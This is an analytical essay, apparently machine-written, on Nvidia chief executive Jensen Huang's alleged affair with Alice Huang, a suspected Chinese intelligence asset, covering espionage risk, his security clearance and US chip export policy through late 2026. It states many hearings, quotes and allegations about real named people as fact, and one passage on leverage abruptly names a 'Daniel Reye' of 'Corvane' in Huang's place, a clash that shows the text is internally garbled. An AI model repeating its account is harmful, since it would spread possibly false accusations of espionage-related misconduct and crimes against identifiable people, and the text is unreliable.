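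### What officials can do with such a finding

The easiest choice for officials is to keep watching. They may learn what the other side wants, who else works for it and how it communicates, without having to accuse anyone on incomplete evidence. But if Alice Huang was working for Beijing, each month that officials watched without intervening gave her another month of access to the head of the world's most valuable chip company.

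US officials can also cut off sales without mentioning espionage. An interagency committee chaired by the Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List by majority vote. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen". Megaspeed would have learned from a listing that it was under suspicion, and might have had time to move hardware. A listing would also have ended business that may have been entirely lawful.

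Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to the joint statement. This made a government listing seem less urgent, but it was a poor substitute because Nvidia's internal "no-sell" list bound only Nvidia. In July, Megaspeed ordered 249 racks of Nvidia's newest chips through the server maker Aivres. Those racks would have required a licence if the government had listed Megaspeed in June, but it did not do so until November 2026, after the story had become public.

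Prosecuting a suspected spy is difficult when much of the evidence comes from secret surveillance, because prosecutors need evidence they can show to a jury. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve unclassified summaries of secret evidence. If the judge finds that a summary would not let the defendant mount substantially the same defense, the government may have to choose between disclosing the original and risking dismissal of the charge. Prosecutors also need to get the defendant into court. Singapore's extradition treaty with the United States is old and has a fixed list of offenses, which might not cover export violations. China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

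### Defensive briefings

A defensive briefing is a warning from US security officials, usually the FBI, to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. Agents visit the person, name the suspect or describe the approach in general terms, and give advice on what to do. They do not need to show evidence, and the briefing is not an accusation.

Around 2015, for example, the FBI warned Eric Swalwell, a California congressman, about Christine Fang, a Chinese woman who had helped raise money for his campaign. US officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. Swalwell cut off contact with her. Fang left the United States in mid-2015, and prosecutors never publicly charged her.

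The FBI made the opposite choice in 2016, when it decided not to warn Trump's election campaign about possible Russian contacts. Its head of counterintelligence, Bill Priestap, later told the Justice Department's inspector general that anyone in the campaign who was working with the Russians would probably have changed tactics or tried to hide what they were doing. Trump complained for years that nobody had warned him.

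The case for not warning an executive is stronger if he is romantically or sexually involved with the suspected spy. He might not believe the agents and might ask her whether it was true. She might then change her phone and tell the ministry. If the intelligence came from intercepting a foreign officer's communications, the agencies could lose that source and whatever it was revealing about other cases. They would also have to consider that the executive might be a willing participant, which they couldn't rule out when they first discovered the relationship.

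This argument weakens with time, because surveillance usually yields less new information as the months pass, while the target's losses add up. It was also weaker here than in most cases, because officials could have warned Jensen Huang without mentioning intelligence. Megaspeed was under investigation for export violations, Nvidia had known about the inquiry since May 2025, and Singapore was holding Alice Huang's passport. An FBI agent could have advised him to keep away from an executive whose company was under investigation. Teter gave him much the same advice on those grounds in 2026, without revealing any government secrets.

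The silence became especially hard to defend in May 2026, when Trump was about to take Huang to Beijing. According to the published summary of Teter's testimony, the two Huangs met in China that month. Rubio apparently learned only during the flight that Huang was coming, which left little time for a formal briefing. But a president can disclose classified information on his own authority, so a private word from Trump to Huang would have been enough.

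Huang says that he never received a defensive briefing. No official appears to have contradicted him publicly, and the reports that Trump kept him in the dark support him. He may still have had general warnings. People with US security clearances receive regular training on foreign intelligence approaches, so if his clearance was active, he should have known that an affair with a Chinese customer was a risk. Such training would not have told him that his own government suspected her.

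Goldman, in an article reprinted by Factkeepers, asks whether the FBI and the CIA gave a warning and, if so, whether someone suppressed it. The FBI has more to explain, since warning Americans is mainly its job and the CIA has no police powers at home. If the reports about Rubio's memo are accurate, a warning reached the top of the government. The reports do not establish whether the FBI proposed a briefing that someone refused, held back to protect its surveillance, or assumed that the decision belonged to the White House because Huang was the president's friend.

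## What China could have gained from access to Huang

"We are here today because our national security was jeopardized," Senator Tim Scott said as he opened the 3 December hearing, according to the transcript by Hendrix. Three weeks earlier Mowshowitz had made a stronger claim, that national security "has been compromised". To show that leaked information harmed the United States, one would need to establish four things:

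1. Huang held information that Beijing wanted and could not easily get elsewhere.
2. Alice Huang had access to it.
3. Some of it reached Beijing.
4. Its arrival did damage.

All four premises have to be true of the same piece of information. For instance, if Huang knew how many chips OpenAI had ordered, and Alice Huang could reach his phone, that would prove little unless the orders were on the phone. Scott's word, "jeopardized", requires only the first two premises, and the evidence for those is fairly good. There is very little public evidence for the other two.

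### What Huang knew

Huang had information that Beijing wanted. Yet he told the House chairmen that he was not aware of Chinese intelligence's interest in his technology, or of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later, he wrote in his Senate statement that he "of course" knew that China wanted the most sophisticated AI chips. Huang could have known this without knowing that Chinese spies were after the chips, but that is a weak distinction for the head of Nvidia to rely on.

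Nvidia's product plans were probably worth less than they sound, because Huang announces the main ones himself. In March 2025 he presented chip generations up to 2028. A Chinese rival such as Huawei would gain far more from the detailed designs, but a chief executive has little reason to carry those around. Learning from him that a new chip was late, or what Nvidia was designing to stay under the export limits, would still have helped a competitor plan.

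Chinese buyers would have been more interested in how Nvidia allocates its chips. Nvidia cannot make enough of its best products, so it has to decide who gets them first. Anyone who knew the schedule would know which data centres in Malaysia or Thailand were about to have capacity to rent or hardware to divert. That information would be out of date within months.

A government would learn more from customers' orders. The chips that American AI developers have ordered for the coming year largely determine how big a model they can train. The large cloud companies publish their total investment, but not how many chips of each type they are buying or for whom. Huang would have known the rough numbers by heart, so he could have revealed them in conversation.

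Information about weaknesses in enforcement was probably the most useful commercially, because a smuggler can act on it immediately. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House chairmen that Nvidia does not automatically notify server makers when it puts a customer on its "no-sell" list. A blocked customer who knew this would order from a server maker instead. Teter also said that Nvidia had known since late 2024 that the Commerce Department was checking what had happened to Megaspeed's chips after delivery.

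It is less clear how much of this Jensen Huang knew. He told the chairmen that he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company. The chairmen thought this ignorance disgraceful in a chief executive, but if he was equally uninformed when he was seeing Alice Huang, he had less to reveal.

The president's thinking could have been worth more to Beijing than any of this, though only for a short time. Huang held closed-door meetings with Trump and Republican senators in early December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, days before Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. By the dates Huang gave the Senate, the affair was still going on. In May 2026 he flew to Beijing with the president. The next month he said that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night", according to Boak (2026), in *Jensen Huang on his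 relationship with Trump*.

Before the summit, Chinese negotiators would have wanted to know whether Trump was prepared to offer better chips and what he expected in return. Huang may have had a good idea of both, or he may have known only what Trump had last told him, and Trump could have changed his mind before the talks began.

### What Alice Huang could have learned from him

Nvidia first responded publicly that Huang's dealings with her were "not unusual or unexpected", which implied that she received what any large customer receives. That is a good defence for some of this information. A cloud company spending billions has to know when the next chips will ship, how many it will get, and how much power and cooling they need. Suppliers normally share such things under confidentiality agreements, so Megaspeed could have properly learned its own allocation and part of Nvidia's product plans.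 But other customers' orders and the president's intentions are not ordinary business information.

Huang told the senators that the two met at the end of 2023, at a dinner Nvidia gave in Southeast Asia for new cloud customers (transcribed in Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). He told the House that their communication was "sporadic" and had stopped only a few months earlier. That gave her far fewer chances to learn things than a wife or close colleague would have had, but they could have discussed an upcoming summit over a single dinner.

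In his written statement, Huang said that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her". At the hearing he said, more cautiously, that he did not believe he had, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia CEO says suspected Chinese spy was able to reach his devices*. The cautious version is easier to believe. Someone who has run a company for 33 years may mention something that outsiders don't know, such as that supply will be tight next quarter, without noticing, and later honestly deny having revealed a secret.

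### The phone and the laptop

The House chairmen asked Huang whether he had ever fallen asleep or left the room when Alice Huang could get at his devices. He answered "Yes" and said it had happened in Shanghai, possibly in 2024. He also said he had a phone and a personal computer with nonpublic information about Nvidia on them, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Left Devices Unattended with Possible Spy* (2026). At the Senate hearing, where Senator Ruben Gallego reminded him that he was under oath, he denied giving her unsupervised access. He had also been under oath in the House.

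The House answer establishes only that she had an opportunity to access the devices. The Jerusalem Post points out that it does not show that she touched them, unlocked them or read anything on them.

She could have photographed messages and documents in that room within a few minutes if the devices were unlocked or if she knew the passcode, perhaps from watching him type it. Otherwise, breaking into an up-to-date phone or an encrypted laptop would have taken special equipment, which a businesswoman would be unlikely to own unless an intelligence service had supplied it. Her first reported contact with an officer of the Ministry of State Security was in the spring of 2025. If the Shanghai trip was in 2024, she would have needed an earlier connection that no one has reported, or her own reason to look.

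Chinese intelligence did not need Alice Huang's help to copy devices in Shanghai. Officers there can enter a hotel room while the guest is at dinner, as Xu Yanjun's colleagues did to copy the engineers' computers. Companies therefore give travelling employees "loaner" devices, which hold little or no company data and which the company can wipe afterwards. Teter testified that Nvidia trains its employees to use them in certain countries. If Huang took his usual phone and laptop to Shanghai, he exposed the information on them whether or not Alice Huang was in the room. That would make the lapse more serious, but the affair may then have added little to the risk.

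Huang has since replaced his devices. If he or Nvidia kept the old ones, investigators could check them for spyware or unexplained logins during the trip. A clean result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because photographing a screen leaves no trace on the device.

### Whether any of it reached Beijing

*FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that US intelligence tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China's spy agency during the affair. Those contacts would have given her a way to pass on anything useful she learned. The Times had also reported that US officials believed she was passing information to Beijing, but no published report identifies any particular fact about Nvidia that she allegedly passed.

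That silence is weak evidence that nothing important got through. The officials who spoke to reporters described an alleged affair, the surveillance and the dates of her meetings, and some of them would probably have been tempted to mention a stolen chip design as well. But they may have held it back to protect a source, or the agencies may have known that she met the officer without knowing what they said.

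Her business partner Kang Wei could have been a second route to Huang, since US agencies reportedly had evidence that he worked with the ministry. The Information reported that Huang and Kang had met through the video game industry, but Huang told the House chairmen that he does not know Kang. Huang may have forgotten an introduction at a trade event.

Information did reach Megaspeed's lawyers in one case. Teter testified that he told them about his conversations with the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

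How much harm that did depends on what the bureau had told Teter. Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation, because US agents had interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025. Merely confirming this would have done little harm, but passing on what the investigators planned to do next would have given their suspect time to prepare. Teter may not have meant any harm, since lawyers for a supplier and its customer often share information when both face the same inquiry.

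The chairmen also say that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, and Teter shared draft security conditions for H200 sales with "Chinese military companies", which then proposed changes. Such an exchange could show Beijing what Washington would accept, even if it had no one close to Huang. The department presumably meant the companies to see the draft, since a government has to tell buyers its terms at some point.

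### How much damage it could have done

A leak from Huang would have done damage only if Beijing could use it. Smugglers were already taking large numbers of chips to China, and most of them presumably had no inside information from him. A tip about enforcement might have made it easier for Megaspeed to divert chips, if it diverted any, but could hardly explain smuggling on that scale. If a remark about Trump's plans helped Chinese negotiators in May 2026, outsiders could not separate its effect from everything else that shaped the talks.

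After a suspected compromise, security officials usually carry out a damage assessment without waiting for proof that an adversary used a secret. They list what the person could have exposed, assume the other side has it, and work out what to change. Nvidia might have to treat a product schedule as known to its competitors, or the Commerce Department might have to move an inspection. These changes might be necessary even if Alice Huang never looked at the laptop. No US agency has published a damage assessment for this case.

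On 6 December, ABC's George Stephanopoulos asked Attorney General Todd Blanche whether leaving her alone with the devices would mean that national security was compromised. Blanche avoided the question in the excerpt posted by Rupar (2026). He accused Stephanopoulos of picking out news articles based on anonymous sources, but the testimony about the devices came from Huang himself. Blanche also said that what mattered was whether Huang had committed a crime, and that he had not. However, a careless executive can expose valuable information without breaking any law.

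### Leverage from a concealed affair

China could also have benefited without learning any secrets from Daniel Reye, the chief executive of Corvane. Until November 2026, Reye was hiding a relationship that could cost him his job and badly damage his marriage. Anyone who could prove it could have blackmailed him. The ministry may well have had proof, since US officials told congressional staff that it may have been watching the woman he was seeing.

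In the simplest form of blackmail, an officer shows the target a compromising photograph and asks for something. No evidence suggests that this happened to Huang. Blackmail would also have been risky for China, because Huang could have gone to the FBI. China would then have lost any access it had to a man who was already publicly arguing for more chip sales to China.

A milder form of leverage requires no threat. When Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for help during her detention in 2025, he knew that she could expose him, which may have made it harder to refuse even if neither of them mentioned it. His response is the closest the public evidence comes to showing leverage, but he may equally have helped her out of affection, or because her company was a large customer.

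China could have used the relationship as leverage over Huang only while it was secret. Huang says he has told his wife everything, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO said he was not 'in love' with Alice Huang* (2026), and the Financial Times made the relationship public on 6 November. If he had told the board in 2024, he would have faced much of the same embarrassment, but nobody could have used the relationship against him for the next two years.

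### Favours for a customer

Beijing would also have gained if the relationship had made Nvidia more generous to Megaspeed, assuming that Chinese users got the computing power. Teter testified that Megaspeed's ownership and lack of revenue raised no red flags when Nvidia took it on as a customer. The affair can hardly explain this apparent carelessness, because Nvidia approved Megaspeed in 2023, before it began in the second half of 2024.

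Access to Huang could have led to favouritism later. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, the short seller Culper quoted an unnamed Megaspeed employee who said that Alibaba representatives came "every single time" Huang visited Megaspeed's facility. If the employee was right, Megaspeed could offer its main Chinese client regular meetings with Nvidia's chief executive, which many companies would pay a lot for. But Culper stood to profit if the shares fell, and chief executives do visit customers who spend billions.

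The best evidence against favouritism is that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, when by Huang's Senate account the affair was still going on. Gallego, one of his harshest questioners, told Huang that he did not think love explained the sales, and accused him of selling out the country to keep the share price high, according to the transcript by Decoding Fox News.

The help with Singapore is harder to defend, because the customer was under police investigation and suppliers rarely give such customers so much help. As Teter understood it, senior Nvidia executives told him to "find out what's going on", and he took the matter to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

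### The job at Nvidia

An intelligence service would learn far more from an agent employed at a chip company than from someone who occasionally saw its chief executive. Employees can read internal messages, attend meetings and learn who makes decisions, and they can do so for years without arousing suspicion.

Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a job in May 2026, and he reportedly considered her for a government relations post in China. By the New York Times's dates, she was still in touch with a ministry officer at the time. The post would have been particularly sensitive because Nvidia's lobbyists in China need to know what the company hopes to get from Beijing, and they usually need some idea of what it is telling Washington.

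Nobody has reported that Nvidia hired her, but Huang put her in contact with some of his executives, and she advised them on the company's position in China. Advisers mainly give a company information, but they also learn from the questions they are asked. If the executives asked her how Chinese officials would react to a particular product, she would have learned that Nvidia was thinking of offering it.

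She also had good personal reasons to want the job. She had left Megaspeed, Singapore had barred her from returning, and the most powerful person she knew ran the most valuable company in her industry. Her request would look much the same whether the ministry suggested it or she needed work.

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed at least seven months earlier because it could not check where the chips were. Even without the affair or the spying allegation, Megaspeed's former chief executive was an odd candidate to represent Nvidia to the Chinese government.

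### Huang's security clearance

Huang held a Q clearance, the Energy Department's rough equivalent of top secret, which can give access to classified information about nuclear weapons. Two headlines mention these secrets: Oneindia's *Jensen Huang's US Nuclear Secrets Clearance Revoked* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Had Access to US Nuclear Secrets Amid 'Spygate' Probe* (2026). A person with a clearance is eligible to see secrets but also needs a work-related reason to see each one. In *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions*, The Steady State and Cash (2026) stress this distinction and want Congress to find out what duties justified Huang's access.

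The Energy Department's laboratories use supercomputers with Nvidia chips, including Venado at Los Alamos, and a supplier may have to discuss what the machines will calculate. Nobody has alleged that Huang took nuclear information to Shanghai or discussed it with Alice Huang.

Accounts differ on when Huang lost his clearance. On 25 November, two days after his return to Nvidia, sources said he still had it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say*. On 4 December, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it had ended when Huang left the company earlier in November, and that he was "quite unlikely" to get a new one, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026). The sources may have had outdated information or meant a clearance from another agency.

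Wright linked the loss of Huang's security clearance to Huang's departure from Nvidia, though Raw Story's *Jensen Huang's top-secret security clearance was quietly revoked after spy affair* (2026) gives the impression that the affair caused it. Agencies routinely withdraw clearances from people who leave the jobs that required them, so the withdrawal does not show that anyone found he had broken the rules.

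### The rules on foreign contacts and the lawyers' advice

People with a clearance have to tell the government about foreign contacts in two ways. The first is the application form, Standard Form 86, which asks about close or continuing contact in the past seven years with any foreign national to whom the applicant is "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". That clearly includes a lover and may well include a friend from the same industry. Someone else can fill in the form, but the applicant has to sign it.

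The second is a continuing duty to report new contacts. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which has applied across the government since 2017, requires clearance holders to report continuing associations with foreigners that involve "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact". They must report the relationship when it develops, not on the next form. The rule is partly meant to protect the holder, since nobody can blackmail him with an affair his security office already knows about.

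At the Senate hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked Huang whether he had ever reported his relationship with Alice Huang to the federal government. He first said that he did not recall filling out the forms, and then that his attorneys had advised him that he "did not have to disclose Alice in the form". Slashdot's *Huang Says He Had Security Clearance But Did Not Report His Affair* (2026) quotes the New York Times's account.

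The advice may have been correct about the forms themselves. If he signed his last form before he met Alice Huang at the end of 2023, he had no reason to list her. When Gallego pressed him later in the hearing, Jensen Huang said his lawyers had told him the forms "were filled out properly".

But this covers only the form. By late 2024 the relationship was intimate, she was a Chinese citizen, and by his own account they kept in touch for well over a year. Huang told the House chairmen that he did not recall whether he had an active clearance, but by Wright's account he held one until November 2026. If he already held it during the affair, the directive very likely required him to report her, even if his form was accurate and complete.

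Huang also told Gallego that he received the advice after the New York Times published its article on 29 October 2026, so the advice cannot explain why he reported nothing in 2024 or 2025.

The Atlantic concluded that if his testimony was accurate, Huang "may have committed a crime", according to Political Wire's *Maybe Jensen Huang Needs a New Lawyer* (2026). That depends mostly on when he signed his security clearance form. Failing to report a new contact can cost someone a clearance, but prosecutors rarely treat it as a crime on its own. Knowingly giving a false answer on the form is a federal offence punishable by up to five years in prison. If Huang signed a new or updated form after the relationship began and left her out, he could be in serious legal trouble. The agency that granted the clearance should have the signed and dated form.

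## Whether the relationship affected US export policy

The New York Times's sources suggested that China's Ministry of State Security may have hoped Alice Huang would get Nvidia to push for selling its best chips to China. Jensen Huang did push for such sales, and during the affair President Trump twice gave him a good part of what he wanted. But the relationship changed policy only if Alice Huang influenced what Jensen Huang argued and his arguments influenced the government. Although there is fairly good evidence that he influenced Trump, there is almost no evidence that Alice Huang influenced his arguments.

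### Huang's case for selling to China

When Congress called Huang in, he was "doubling down" on his position in his prepared remarks, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He told the Senate in writing that the nation is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

Huang reasons that laboratories tune their software for the chips they have. If Chinese laboratories have Nvidia chips, the models they publish will run best on Nvidia chips, and a company in Indonesia that downloads one will have a reason to buy from Nvidia too. If Washington cuts the Chinese laboratories off, they will tune their models for Huawei's chips, and the Indonesian company will have a reason to buy from Huawei. Huang made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying it would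 be "extremely foolish" to end up with open models that run only on foreign technology and closed ones that run on American technology.

He also argues that bans help Nvidia's Chinese rivals improve faster. Chip designers improve by selling chips, because sales fund the next design and customers find faults in the last one. A ban on Nvidia gives Huawei a protected home market. *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he made this point again in December. In May 2025, Huang called export control "a failure". Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025).

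The argument that lost sales in China also leave less money for American research had some force in 2025 but is weak now. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia took in about $17 billion from China, including Hong Kong, and spent about $13 billion on research and development. That April it announced a $5.5 billion write-down on chips it could no longer sell there. But in a single quarter of 2026 it made $65.3 billion in net profit, and it cannot make enough of its best chips to meet demand, so lost Chinese revenue hardly limits its research.

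Others shared Huang's view. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his colleagues wanted to keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips to hold back Huawei, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*.

### The case for strict controls

Supporters of the controls think Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. These developers have good engineers, cheap electricity and plenty of money. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

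Huawei could not fill the gap quickly. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The median estimate for Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000, or 70% of that number. Buyers probably would not have paid smugglers' prices if domestic chips had been as good and as easy to get. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former State Department official Chris McGuire disputes Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. The economics writer Noah Smith also thinks the controls are holding back Chinese AI (*Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, 2026).

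On this view, each sale makes Chinese models better, and the Chinese military can use those models. Sellers cannot restrict a general-purpose chip to civilian uses such as chatbots. Huang responded on CNN in July 2025 that China's military would not rely on American technology because Washington could cut it off at any time. That may be true, but it weakens his case for selling more chips. If the risk of a cutoff deters Chinese generals, it should also deter the officials who decide what Chinese companies may buy, and more sales will not keep those companies on American technology for long.

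An American supplier can keep Chinese customers only as long as the Chinese government allows it. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Fortune (2025) reported. That September, Chinese officials told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips.

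Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States should drop the export controls. He says that Beijing is already steering companies away from Nvidia, that it launched a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, and that American bans help it by pushing buyers towards local suppliers. But that fund was China's third, and it launched the first two in 2014 and 2019, years before the United States restricted AI chips. Beijing probably wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does, so selling China more chips will not end that ambition. A ban may still give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win.

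Some supporters of tighter limits also argue that chips are scarce, so a chip that goes to China is one that an American company cannot have. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, rejects this argument for the H200, which it says does not compete meaningfully with Nvidia's newer chips for American users.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast Huawei and its manufacturers can expand. If they will match Nvidia in two or three years anyway, American companies lose a large market in return for a short delay. If they will take ten years, the delay is very valuable, especially because AI is improving so fast. The evidence since 2025 about Huawei's output and Beijing's intentions favours supporters of the controls, but it covers too short a period to show what will happen in the 2030s.

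### The decisions, the lobbying and the affair

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) lists the main policy steps up to January 2026. The table adds the others, along with what Huang and Nvidia are known to have done about each step and where the relationship stood at the time. It dates the affair by Huang's account to the Senate, which CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* summarises as late 2024 to "late 2025 or early 2026".

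| Date | Decision | Known lobbying | The relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration requires licences for the best AI chips going to China | No public campaign by Huang; Nvidia designs slower chips to fit the limits | Not yet met |
| October 2023 | Commerce Department tightens the limits and catches the slower chips | Huang warns of damage to US industry in May and sees officials in July | They meet at the end of the year |
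| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the "diffusion rule", which limits chip sales to more than 150 countries | Nvidia condemns the rule | Affair under way |
| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Huang dines at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that month | Under way |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department drops the diffusion rule | Huang calls export control "a failure" | Under way |
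| July 2025 | Administration agrees to license the H20 | Huang meets Trump at the White House days before | Under way |
| August 2025 | Trump takes 15% of H20 revenue from China in return for licences | Trump says Huang bargained him down from 20% | Under way |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi Jinping discuss chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Nvidia has been seeking approval for a reduced Blackwell | Under way |
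| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales for a 25% share; Congress leaves the Gain AI Act out of the defence bill | Huang meets Trump and Republican senators; Nvidia lobbies against the act | Ending or still going on |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department opens H200 licences case by case | None known on this rule | Perhaps over |
| May 2026 | Commerce Department moves to stop sales to Chinese firms' units abroad | Huang travels to Beijing with Trump earlier that month | Over; they meet in China |
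| July 2026 | Lawmakers move three chip measures into the defence bill | Nvidia and AMD lobby against them by September | Over |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department restricts sales to overseas data centres and blacklists Megaspeed | Huang is out of office when the data centre rule appears | Public |
| 3 December 2026 | Senator Tim Scott backs adding the three measures | Huang tells the Senate that government sets policy | Public |

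Huang won two concessions from Trump, one much larger than the other. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under US export limits, and it scores about 2,400 on the Commerce Department's measure of performance. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much.

Seven of the fourteen rows fall within the period of the alleged relationship. This overlap does not show that the relationship influenced policy, because 2025 was also the first year of a new administration that was rewriting its predecessor's rules, and Huang would have lobbied it in any case. The decisions also went both ways. Trump's government stopped the H20 during the same period, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

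### What Huang argued before he met Alice Huang

By his Senate account, Jensen Huang was publicly making his core argument about seven months before he met Alice Huang. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times that if Chinese companies could not buy chips from the United States, they would build their own, and that losing China would do enormous damage to American technology companies. Even if the two met earlier in 2023, the affair began more than a year after the interview.

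Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, made much the same argument to investors in June 2023, saying that American industry would permanently lose opportunities in one of the world's largest markets if there were further restrictions. The next month Huang and the heads of Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington to meet senior officials about China.

Jensen Huang's tone on export controls hardened after the affair began. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Huang says export compliance comes first in China sales* (2026) recounts a 2023 interview in which he described the restrictions as a challenge Nvidia could work through by complying and redesigning its products. Two years later, he was calling the whole policy a failure. But in April 2025 the government had stopped sales of the chip Nvidia had redesigned. Complying had not preserved those sales, and he now had a president who would listen to him, so he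 had good reason to attack the controls more openly whether or not Alice Huang encouraged him.

Huang's public position on sales to China did not visibly change when the relationship ended. He argued for such sales on Patel's podcast in April 2026. *Jensen Huang's China push under scrutiny* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that in October he told Fortune magazine the opportunity in China was "large and growing", and adds that there is no established evidence that the relationship influenced his position. His consistency is only weak evidence that it did not, because people seldom abandon a public position just because a relationship has ended, and his company's interest had not changed.

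People with no connection to Alice Huang wanted the same thing, which is more telling. Mills (2026) reported that September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in these chips, had joined Nvidia in lobbying against the chip provisions of the 2026 defence bill. Sacks argued for the same policy inside the White House. Nvidia stood to gain tens of billions of dollars a year, and almost any chief executive in Huang's place would have argued as he did. If Chinese intelligence hoped that Alice Huang would persuade him to favour selling chips to China, he needed very little persuading.

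Better evidence of her influence would be a request that helped Megaspeed or Beijing without helping Nvidia, such as lobbying for China to get more chipmaking equipment, which would strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. None of the published accounts of Huang's lobbying describes such a request. Investigators could look for one in Nvidia's lobbying files, which should survive even though Huang deletes his own messages.

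Alice Huang could still have had smaller effects. She may have told Jensen Huang what Chinese officials would accept, or made him more eager to argue a case he already believed in. He testified that he passed her ideas about Nvidia's position in China to his executives, apparently in the spring of 2026. This is the only known way she could have influenced the company's China strategy, and it happened after Trump had made both of his big concessions.

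### How much Huang's lobbying changed

There is much better evidence that Huang himself influenced the government. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the H20 reversal to his personal lobbying, which it says convinced the president that America is better off if China depends on American chips. The decision came within days of a White House meeting, which supports this account.

Trump had other reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the administration had tied the H20 to a trade agreement in which China would supply rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Sacks also advised allowing the sales, and from August the government stood to receive a share of the revenue. Huang probably made the decision more likely and faster, but nobody can say whether Trump would have made it without him. Huang also failed to get permission to sell Blackwell chips in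 China, which would have been worth the most to Nvidia there.

Trump allowed the H200 sales in December 2025, about two months after officials reportedly told him that Huang was in a relationship with a presumed Chinese spy. If they did, he could have discounted Huang's advice or asked someone else to check it, but he has not said whether he did either. *Sex, lies, and export controls* (Needham, 2026) blames a system in which the president alone decides who may sell. Anyone who can influence the president's favourite executive might then influence policy, which would be a weakness even if Alice Huang never tried to use it.

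### Weighing his arguments and his word

Mueller complains that the scandal has pushed aside the question of whether export controls are wise, and he has a point. Anyone can check whether an argument's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them. If bans give Huawei a protected market, they do so whether Huang believes it, is paid to say it or heard it from a lover. Similarly, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to keep powerful chips from China, and the fact that his company competes with Chinese developers does not refute him. Motives are a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but they add nothing once someone has checked it.

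Testimony is different because it is hard or impossible for the listener to check. When Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", the public had to rely on his word because Nvidia held the sales records. Such a statement should be less persuasive the more likely the speaker would be to make it even if it were false.

A hypothetical listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a dealer's chips are being smuggled. A frank and well-informed dealer might say there is "no evidence" of smuggling in 90 of 100 cases without it and 10 of 100 cases with it. After hearing him say this, the listener should be 90 percent confident that there is no smuggling. A dealer with a strong interest in the answer might say the same thing in 95 of 100 cases without smuggling and 80 of 100 cases with it, so the listener should then be only about 54 percent confident.

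In 2025, people could allow for Huang's known financial interest in selling chips, but not for a relationship he had hidden. By his own later account, he was having an affair with the chief executive of a customer that the Commerce Department was investigating. A finding of diversion could have ruined her and exposed him. Because he hid this, journalists and officials gave his word more weight than it deserved. His statement might still have been honest. The hidden interest makes it close to worthless as evidence, but does not show that smuggling was happening. That case has to rest on other evidence, such as the servers in Chinese loan filings.

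Before the scandal, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a similar line in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He judged that Huang made self-serving arguments but did not "make provably false factual claims". Huang's "no evidence" claim fits that description well, because it is hard to prove false without knowing what evidence he had seen. Senator Elizabeth Warren was much harsher, telling the December hearing that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify his sales to China, according to Hendrix.

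Some of Huang's arguments also depend on his own word. The argument that controls have failed relies on his figure for the fall in Nvidia's Chinese market share, from 95 to 50 percent. He is also the source for his current claim to have "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China, which he made at the hearing where he conceded that smuggling happens. Both claims need independent support.

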